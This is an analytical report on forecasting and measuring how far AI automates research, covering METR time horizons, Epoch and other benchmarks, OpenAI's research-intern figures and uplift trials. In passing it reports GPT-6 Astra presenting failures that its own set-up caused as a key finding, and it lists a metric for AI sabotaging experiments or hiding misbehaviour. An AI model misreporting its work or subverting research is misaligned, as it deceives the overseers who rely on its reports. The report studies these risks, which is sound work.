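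The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. In August, even the fastest version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Simple extrapolations of other trends gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. A surprise this large is a good reason to revise a model, but the 1.7 figure depends partly on METR's rough guess about how much of the acceleration came from AI. If that guess is too high, the new dates are probably too early.

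Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects much slower change. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that on 27 November Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance of the same event above 50%, a smaller disagreement than the dates suggest. Full automation is a broader milestone than automated AI research, so part of the gap between 2040 and 2027 comes from the difference in definition. Erdil's timelines also seem to have shortened. In April 2025, Patel titled part of an interview with Erdil and a colleague "AGI will take another 3 decades".

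Expert panels have tended to expect slower progress still, at least on questions that anyone can score. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, answered a set of questions on AI research between 20 November and 20 December 2025. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure before the institute had published the results, though 33% was only 5 problems out of 15.

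The panel also forecast when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of at least $10 billion. The median forecast was 2032 among experts and 2033 among superforecasters. Of the survey's questions, this one comes closest to a removal test that outsiders could check, although a company's valuation depends on investors' expectations as well as its output.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to give less weight to the slowest forecasts for the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about removal tests, because a forecaster can be right about benchmarks and revenue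 and still be wrong about what AI could do alone.

### From AI research to every field

Most of these forecasts concern AI research. They matter for biology or engineering only if automating one field would soon lead to automating the others. Cotra and Kokotajlo both argue that it would, and their reasoning can be set out in five premises:

1. AI will soon be able to do AI research with little or no help from people.
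2. AI will then improve much faster, because millions of AI researchers will be doing the work of today's thousands of people.
3. This will soon produce AI that can learn a new skill from far less data than present systems need.
4. AI that learns so efficiently can master the thinking that any field of research requires.
5. Robots, or people following the AI's instructions, can do the physical work.

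If all five are true, automated research in every field follows soon after automated AI research. The argument's supporters take "soon" to mean a year or two. In November, Lifland and his co-authors gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

Erdil mainly disputes the expected acceleration. He gives only a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI with fixed computing power and data will improve itself through many rounds before the gains run out. Forethought's median estimate of an eightfold speed-up in software progress would support the argument, but it depends on how far extra thinking can replace computing power. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that a company that replaced all its staff might do research twice as fast, or ten or twenty times as fast. In July he nevertheless considered fully automated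 AI research plausible in 2028, about a year earlier than he had in January.

The claim about learning is harder to assess, because AI has improved most where a computer can check its answers. Wiblin notes that nobody has published good evidence on how much training on such tasks improves performance on messier ones. His example of messy work is a café in Stockholm that an AI manages. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it sometimes forgot to order food, and in two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many cafés run by people also lose money at first, so the losses are weaker evidence of the AI's limits than mistakes like forgetting to order food.

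Greenblatt found a similar gap within computing in early 2026. On two large software projects whose results were easy to check, his agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On a difficult AI research task, they made between a few days and just over a week of progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and at deciding which ones were worth pursuing. Newer models have improved, but the experiment shows that agents can complete months of coding work and still have much weaker research judgement.

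Kokotajlo replies that automated researchers would quickly remove such weaknesses. How convincing this is depends on how AI came to automate AI research. If it reached parity through enormous numbers of fast coders, while people still supplied the best ideas, we would have little reason to expect good judgement in chemistry. But if firing everyone would slow AI research by only 5%, AI would already have good judgement in at least one field. Using this stricter standard barely changed Greenblatt's forecast, but meeting it would be much better evidence for the rest of the argument.

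Even very efficient learning requires some experience. An AI that could learn to grow a difficult type of cell from ten attempts would still have to make them, and each might take two weeks. But every copy of the AI could then use what one had learned, whereas a human biologist has to train each student separately.

### The step to physical work

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) distinguishes a "technology explosion", in which AI greatly speeds up research, from an "industrial explosion" in physical production. The distinction is useful because one can know how to do something and still lack the machines to do it.

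Cotra expects the AI that emerges from automated AI research to learn mining, electrical engineering and chip manufacturing quickly. She thinks the main task would then be building enough robots and other machines for it to control, which could take a long time. Cotra mentioned that about 10,000 humanoid robots are currently in production. A stock of 10,000 would grow to about 10 million in ten years if it doubled every year, or in two and a half years if it doubled every three months. More intelligent AI might design robots that are easier to build, but factories would still need time to make them.

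Forecasts differ most on this step. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he saw a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

However, automating research does not require self-sufficiency. A biology laboratory can buy its instruments and electricity from companies that employ people, and it could keep technicians to carry out the AI's instructions. Cotra raises this possibility when she considers how many people an AI population would need, and how much they would have to know if the AI could direct them.

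A removal test for biology must therefore specify which people leave. If only the scientists leave, a laboratory could pass while technicians continue to handle the samples. If the technicians leave too, even the robot scientist Adam would fail, because it would run out of supplies. The scientists-only version is more relevant to Karnofsky's worry about a shortage of minds, and AI will probably meet it years before the other. A forecast of "automated biology" that doesn't specify the version could refer to either date.

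A field could pass either version of the threshold without moving faster, because slow steps such as clinical trials can take just as long with an AI in charge. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues more generally that no milestone reached in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim could be right even if all the premises about AI research and learning are true, because the premises concern what AI can do, not how quickly the rest of the world can use it.

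### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

Forecasters could avoid many of these difficulties by describing a whole future instead of a single threshold. LEAP tried this in its first survey, and the result shows how easily a question's wording can change what a forecast means.

The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI shortens years of research to days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI helps with literature reviews and data analysis, but nearly all breakthroughs still come from laboratories run by people. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

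The survey had told the experts to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality, so they had not given those probabilities. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the difference in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025). Similarly, a poll predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

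Two experts could give the same answer to LEAP's question while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. Suppose one sees a 25% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. This expert would answer with the weighted average, 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5%. A second expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 27.5% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, would also answer 27.5%.

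One of the report's authors replied that the institute had chosen this form so that it could score the answers. If experts gave their probability of "rapid progress", people in 2030 might disagree about whether it had happened, whereas a vote by the panel provides a definite result. This is a reasonable purpose, but this form changed what the question measured. The institute had corrected the report by 2 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now also gives the 23% as the expected share of panellists.

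Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, by 2030 AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots would load dishwashers in some homes. Experts had no option for less progress, which might have led them to expect more. The report's author answered that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

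The software part of the slow scenario no longer looks ambitious. According to Wiblin, by July 2026 the best models were often completing well-specified programming tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem also goes well beyond the research the scenario describes. The complaint about the survey's choices was still fair, because a survey should include the outcomes its respondents consider possible. Parts of the scenario have advanced at different speeds, so a panel voting in 2030 will have to decide how to weigh household chores against mathematical research.

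The same problem would arise if a panel had to judge whether AI research had reached parity. The panel would have to guess the result of an experiment nobody had run, and forecasters would have to predict the panel's opinions as well as the AI's abilities. A company could get a clearer answer from a smaller experiment by randomly assigning similar research projects to people without AI, to AI without people, and to both together. Each project would have a fixed budget and three months, and outside researchers would grade the results without knowing who produced them. The forecast would then resolve on actual results, although the experiment would test parity only for projects of that size.

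## Testing research ability with benchmarks and graded work

Most of the evidence about what AI can do in research comes from tests much smaller than a three-month trial. Many of these tests cover one part of the work, such as answering hard questions, reproducing papers, running experiments or judging ideas, and a few cover whole projects. The best models now answer hard questions almost perfectly, but they do much worse at judging ideas and at projects that need good judgement throughout.

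### Questions with one right answer

The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath from mathematics problems with definite answers that a program can check. A model gets credit only for its answer, not for the argument behind it. When Epoch introduced Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had previously solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. A saturated benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* describes a separate benchmark of real unsolved problems, where a model has to produce new mathematics.

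*TheoPhysEval* (2026) applies a similar method to theoretical physics. Its 50 problems come from current research and were unpublished, so models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Agents could use the same tools as a working physicist. A program graded only their final answers. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each.

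Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. When a model is right 98% of the time, errors in the answer key can easily outnumber the model's mistakes. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade answers to leading physics benchmarks and concluded that some of the evaluations were broken and that models had nearly saturated the benchmarks.

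These results are remarkable, but in each case someone had already turned a research question into a problem with one answer. A physicist can spend months working out which calculation would settle a question, then do the calculation in a day.

### Reproducing papers and running experiments

In a reproduction test, an agent tries to reproduce the results of a published paper. Graders can compare the agent's results with the published ones, but they also need to examine its code, since an agent could copy the published numbers without doing the work. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap from July 2026, reports that agents on reproducibility benchmarks were less accurate than random guessing in some settings. Those benchmarks tested older models, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

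Tests of how well an agent runs experiments often measure how much it can improve one number. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, an agent tries to change the code that trains a small language model so that the model reaches a fixed level of performance in less time. METR (2026) used a version of this task to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks (tasks where a program can check success), mainly because of its strong speedrun result and information from Anthropic. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

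In biology, laboratory work can test an AI system's designs. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* that OpenAI used GPT-6.2 to design proteins that would attach to particular targets. Of the 322 proteins that a laboratory made and tested, 35 attached, or about 11%. That rate may be very useful in a laboratory. If each design had an independent 11% chance of attaching, a biologist who tested 20 of them would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that worked. The score covers only the design step, and a protein that attaches to its target may still be useless as a drug.

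### Judging ideas

*How Far Are AI Scientists from Changing the World?* (Xie, Weng and colleagues, August 2025) reported that language models could suggest hypotheses about as novel as those of human experts, but had trouble assessing which were feasible.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement directly by asking models which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models did no better. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test and found two newer models near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra below it.

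With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The best model's score was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the results give little reason to think the models' judgement got worse between August and November. The gap between the models and people is more convincing. But the labels record what experts thought of the proposals, not which ones led to good research, so a model with unusual but correct opinions would score badly.

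METR found similar weaknesses with a different method. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

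### Completing whole projects

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round. Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results against a rubric, a list of requirements they would expect an employee's work to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to AI. In October 2026, the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

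In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them bad at judging when to stop.

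*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of a bad finding from the October round. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their output too tightly, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. An automatic check could easily have passed the work, because the code ran and the percentage was correct.

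A score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of a researcher's job. Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. Someone then has to find and fix the mistakes. But the average also leaves out some of AI's successes. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average could stay below 100% while AI takes over more of the work.

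Models also score low on other broad tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers eleven areas, including biology, materials science, chip design and improving AI itself, and the best model scores 12%. But designers usually want a new benchmark to be hard, and scores can rise quickly. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, they went from 5% to saturation in 14 months. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early results on InnovationEval, another Epoch test, that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

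Projects are also harder to grade than answers. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) tested seven models on 50 physics research tasks, three times each, and automatically graded how much of each task they accomplished and whether the evidence completed the research. Five physics experts reviewed a selection of the grades and agreed with 81.8% of the individual judgements, but with only 75.9% of those relevant to whether the research was complete. An error rate of about a quarter on those judgements could easily hide a real difference between two models.

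In almost all these projects, a person chose the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that was given only a sentence or two about the research area, chose its own questions, and produced five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers as acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, with low scores for novelty and generality. Nobody had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions, so the absolute ratings mean little. The low novelty scores are still consistent with King's judgement that people remain better at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable.

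### METR's time horizon

A benchmark score means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the questions are. METR's time horizon expresses difficulty as the time a skilled person would need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. This is different from how long the agent can keep working, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

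1. METR pays professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Some tasks have only an expert's estimate.
2. The agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and people check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

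The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the time. If *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks, 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 7 minutes. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% ones, because measuring those would require many more very short tasks.

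| Model | METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that long and the model could do most of the others. METR warned in May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Newsroom America gives the doubling time as four months. At that rate since Opus 4.6, the horizon would have reached nearly 60 hours by November, but this is an extrapolation.

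The trend is more robust than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every four months, that error would shift a forecast by about five months. This is small compared with the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic over whether a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years or six weeks.

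Multiplying the length of a task by a given factor does not always increase its difficulty by the same amount, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises steeply, among tasks that take months.

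### Why checkable tasks give longer horizons

METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. In its earlier studies, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. For example, code might pass every test but be impossible to maintain, so a person would reject it.

One reason is that an agent can often check its own work on such tasks. Suppose a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If it can't detect its errors, its chance of finishing without one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Now suppose a test catches every error and the agent gets a second try. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the whole project succeeds about 95% of the time. With the test, the agent could do a project of about 410 steps with the same 36% chance of success, so its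 horizon is about 20 times longer even though its accuracy on each try is still 95%.

Training widens the gap because developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked. This is easy when a program can assign the reward, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder when the task is choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

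The people in METR's comparison also lack real researchers' familiarity with their projects, so a 2-hour task is one that would take a new employee about 2 hours. Someone who already knew the project might finish much faster, and the agent's horizon would be shorter if measured against that person's times.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because the comparison mixes different tasks and scoring methods, and uses horizons estimated from a general index of AI capabilities. More troubling for forecasters, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the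 extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the horizon's doubling time on checkable tasks will be a poor guide to its doubling time on research.

### Is reliability now the limit?

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* argues that autonomous science is now limited by a "capability-reliability gap" between what systems can propose and what people can trust, rather than by the raw capability of models. It cites benchmarks on which agents approach experts at closed questions but complete only a small fraction of open-ended projects. It also cites a study of agents in commercial use, which found that most ran for only a few steps before a person intervened and that the teams using them named reliability as the biggest obstacle.

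Repeated attempts can help show whether an agent fails a task because it is unreliable or because it lacks the ability. An unreliable agent will succeed if given enough attempts, while one that lacks the ability will fail every time. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which is close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Greater reliability would have helped only with the last group.

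The claim holds up well when results are quick to check. GPT-6.2's protein designs fail 89% of the time, but a laboratory can still use them because it can tell which ones attached. OpenAI could run thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem and keep the one proof that worked. An 89% failure rate would be a severe problem when checking is slow, as with a new material whose structure is in dispute.

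The claim that models are capable but unreliable does not fit the evidence on judgement. If models could design good evaluations but did so unreliably, METR's researchers should have found at least a few useful ones, but they found none. No model met Epoch's standard on any of its tasks either.

If a model is right 60% of the time on TASTE and its errors are independent, a majority vote of 11 attempts would be right about 75% of the time, nearly as often as people. But attempts by the same model tend to share its mistakes, as Bisht and colleagues' experiment with repetitive hypotheses suggests. Voting also doesn't help a model that is right only half the time, because such a model shows no preference for better research.

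The dispute is partly about definitions, since the roadmap counts poor results on open-ended research as a lack of reliability. The distinction between reliability and judgement matters to developers because the remedies differ. Automatic checks and repeated attempts can make a capable agent reliable, but poor judgement requires better training or human involvement. Judgement also affects reliability directly. For example, GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment would have been sound if the model had investigated why 22% of the runs were empty.

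### Testing breadth, autonomy and acceleration together

FrontierMath covers one field and GDPx covers several, but a score on either cannot show how much faster research would go. A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an agent can finish alone, but not whether anyone would have chosen those tasks.

Two existing methods supply useful parts of a test that could cover all three properties. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduces "shadow evaluations", in which an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The authors have spent months on the question, so they can see mistakes that another reviewer might miss, but they might also mark down a good approach because it differs from their own. The method also doesn't test whether the agent can choose a research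 question. To test that, organisers could give the agent only the field and ask the authors to compare its question with theirs.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measures how much faster people work with a newer model. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight working hours to make a program that adjusts a language model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The comparison between the two models is fair, but it covers only one task with a single number to improve, and no group worked without AI.

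A combined test could compare people alone, AI alone and both together, as the three-month trial does, on unpublished projects in mathematics, chemistry, engineering and medicine. Organisers would record every decision a person made. The time for each project would have to include failed runs and the hours people spent checking, or a system could look fast when people had done the slow work. In the laboratory sciences, the test would also need more than one round of experiments, because an agent that designs one good experiment may still misread the result and choose a bad experiment next.

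## Measuring the effect on real research

Researchers can also measure how AI affects work that people would be doing anyway. This avoids guessing how closely a test resembles real research, but makes it harder to know how the work would have gone without AI. AI companies hold the most detailed data, and in September 2026 OpenAI published an unusually full account of its own research.

### OpenAI's research intern

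In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had met the goal. It defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Such a system is at about level 2 on King's scale of autonomy.

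OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says would work under human supervision. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. According to a summary of *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center".

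OpenAI's figures fall into three groups:

| Kind of figure | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. |
| Activity | Researchers contributed code faster. Experiments per person reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. |
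| Results | Agents' success rate on researchers' tasks generally rose from January to July. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours, someone had to intervene at least once. |

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The figure measures time spent, although Kahn describes it as three days of "research output". Eight hours spent on an approach that fails add as much to the total as eight hours spent solving a problem.

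Only the figures on results are direct evidence of whether OpenAI met its goal, because spending, running time and the number of experiments would also rise if agents produced a lot of work that researchers threw away. The interventions don't count against the claim, since the definition includes human direction and human interns need help too. But a task of 4 to 8 hours takes at most one working day, while the definition includes tasks that take a few days. OpenAI doesn't say what success rate it required on those longer tasks.

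OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often on those tasks, the published success rates are too high. The claim is plausible and fits what other tests have found about long coding tasks, but outsiders can't confirm it from these figures.

The share of planning matters more for the 2028 goal. OpenAI measured it in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Tokens are a poor measure of who does the planning, because deciding to drop a project may take one sentence while its code takes thousands of lines. OpenAI also says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, which is better evidence that agents do little of the planning.

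### More experiments or more computers?

OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power has grown significantly since 2025, which could explain some of the rise in experiments. If experiments per person doubled while computing power per person tripled, researchers would be running a third fewer experiments per unit of computing power, and the extra computing power alone could account for the increase. It would be fairer to compare teams that have the same computing power but use agents to different degrees.

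Measures based on a single model can mislead too. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its new Astra model to more secure research environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, researchers allocated 59.2% less computing power to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models. Increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop, so the total hardly changed. Someone tracking only the newest models would have wrongly concluded that this kind of research had fallen sharply.

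### From more code to more research

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, estimates how much more research this represents. Suppose researchers spent a share *b* of their time on coding before AI, the amount of code grows by a factor *M*, and AI speeds up nothing else. In a standard economic model, their total output then grows by a factor of

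*M*ᵇ

If *b* is one half, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research.

This estimate changes little if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. Over a wide range of assumptions, Kwa gets between 2.75 and 2.91, because researchers choose how to use the time they save. If extra code were of little use without more thinking and writing, they would spend that time thinking and writing instead of producing so much code. In the extreme case, every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. People who spent half their time on that other work could at most double it, so they would have no reason to write more than twice as much code.

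The estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. In a METR trial in 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, although this figure is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase is really about 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps most with unimportant code, researchers' output then rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1, compared with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5. Researchers may also be writing code because it has become fun, which the model does not account for.

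An increase in research output doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because progress also needs computing power. On one assumption that Kwa cites, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would speed up AI progress by a factor of about 1.8, so eight times as much code may not even double the pace of progress. METR's later assessment of Anthropic implies a similar factor of 1.7, though both figures are rough.

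### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

OpenAI classified its agents' work using a list of research tasks that Epoch AI had published in June. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks. Economists use the database to study automation, but its descriptions are too broad for classifying AI research. For example, the entry closest to an AI researcher includes the task of analysing problems and developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

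Epoch's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories:

| Category | Work it includes |
|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Developing research ideas and engineering plans |
| Build | Writing code and preparing data |
| Run | Training and testing models, and keeping the hardware working |
| Analyse | Interpreting experiments and studying how models behave |
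| Communicate | Reporting findings, giving feedback and explaining decisions |

Epoch rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task, but a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch's scale can show that AI leads the coding but adds little to choosing projects, whereas King's scale gives a whole system a single level.

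Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and suggests that companies' internal benchmarks could provide better ones. It also proposes using the list to sort records of how companies use AI. OpenAI's report does this. Its results show which tasks agents work on, but not how much of each task they do alone.

Forecasters could track the fraction of tasks that AI has automated, but this fraction depends on how finely Epoch divides the work. Splitting coding into ten tasks instead of five would raise the fraction without any change in AI. It could also be high while research remains slow, if one of the remaining tasks is a bottleneck. Some tasks may never need to be done by AI. Epoch's example is writing a memo that summarises the main findings, which AI systems might not need if they can share information in other ways.

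### Fourteen metrics for automation

In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics of automated AI research and its effects. Besides how much AI does, the metrics cover whether people can still understand and control the work. These are some of the most useful:

| Metric | What it could reveal | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Whether AI is replacing paid staff | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | The share also rises when a company trains larger models |
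| How companies divide their computing power | Whether internal agents are doing more work | Companies; outsiders can make rough estimates | More efficient agents need less computing power for the same work |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they are moving from doing research to directing and checking AI | Companies, using software that outside groups could build | Time does not measure quality or mental effort |
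| AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI influences which models a company trains and releases | Companies, by surveying staff | Staff may understate AI's part to protect their reputations |
| Defects in AI's work | Whether human checking is keeping up | Companies | Errors in research may come to light years later |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How often AI sabotages experiments or hides misbehaviour | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | AI may avoid detection |

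The spending share is the easiest of these to calculate, because companies already keep the accounts, but it can rise without AI taking over any work. Suppose a company spends $60 million on computing for research and $40 million on everything else, mostly salaries. If it buys twice as much computing power to train a larger model, the share rises from 60% to 75%. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest combining this metric with data on how the company uses its computing power. A rising share would be much better evidence of automation if internal agents accounted for most of the increase.

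Another possible measure is the number of researchers, which outsiders can estimate from public sources such as LinkedIn. A growing staff is weak evidence against automation, because people can become more valuable as AI does more of the work around them. A company could therefore keep hiring until AI can do the last tasks too.

Most of these metrics measure what has already happened, and they could miss the most important change. If choosing research directions were the last task that needed people, automating it might greatly speed up progress but barely change a measure of how many tasks AI does.

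### Developers with and without AI

Random assignment solves some of these problems. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks. AI made the tasks take 19% longer, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster (summary reproduced in Language Log, *The effect of AI tools on coding*).

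METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

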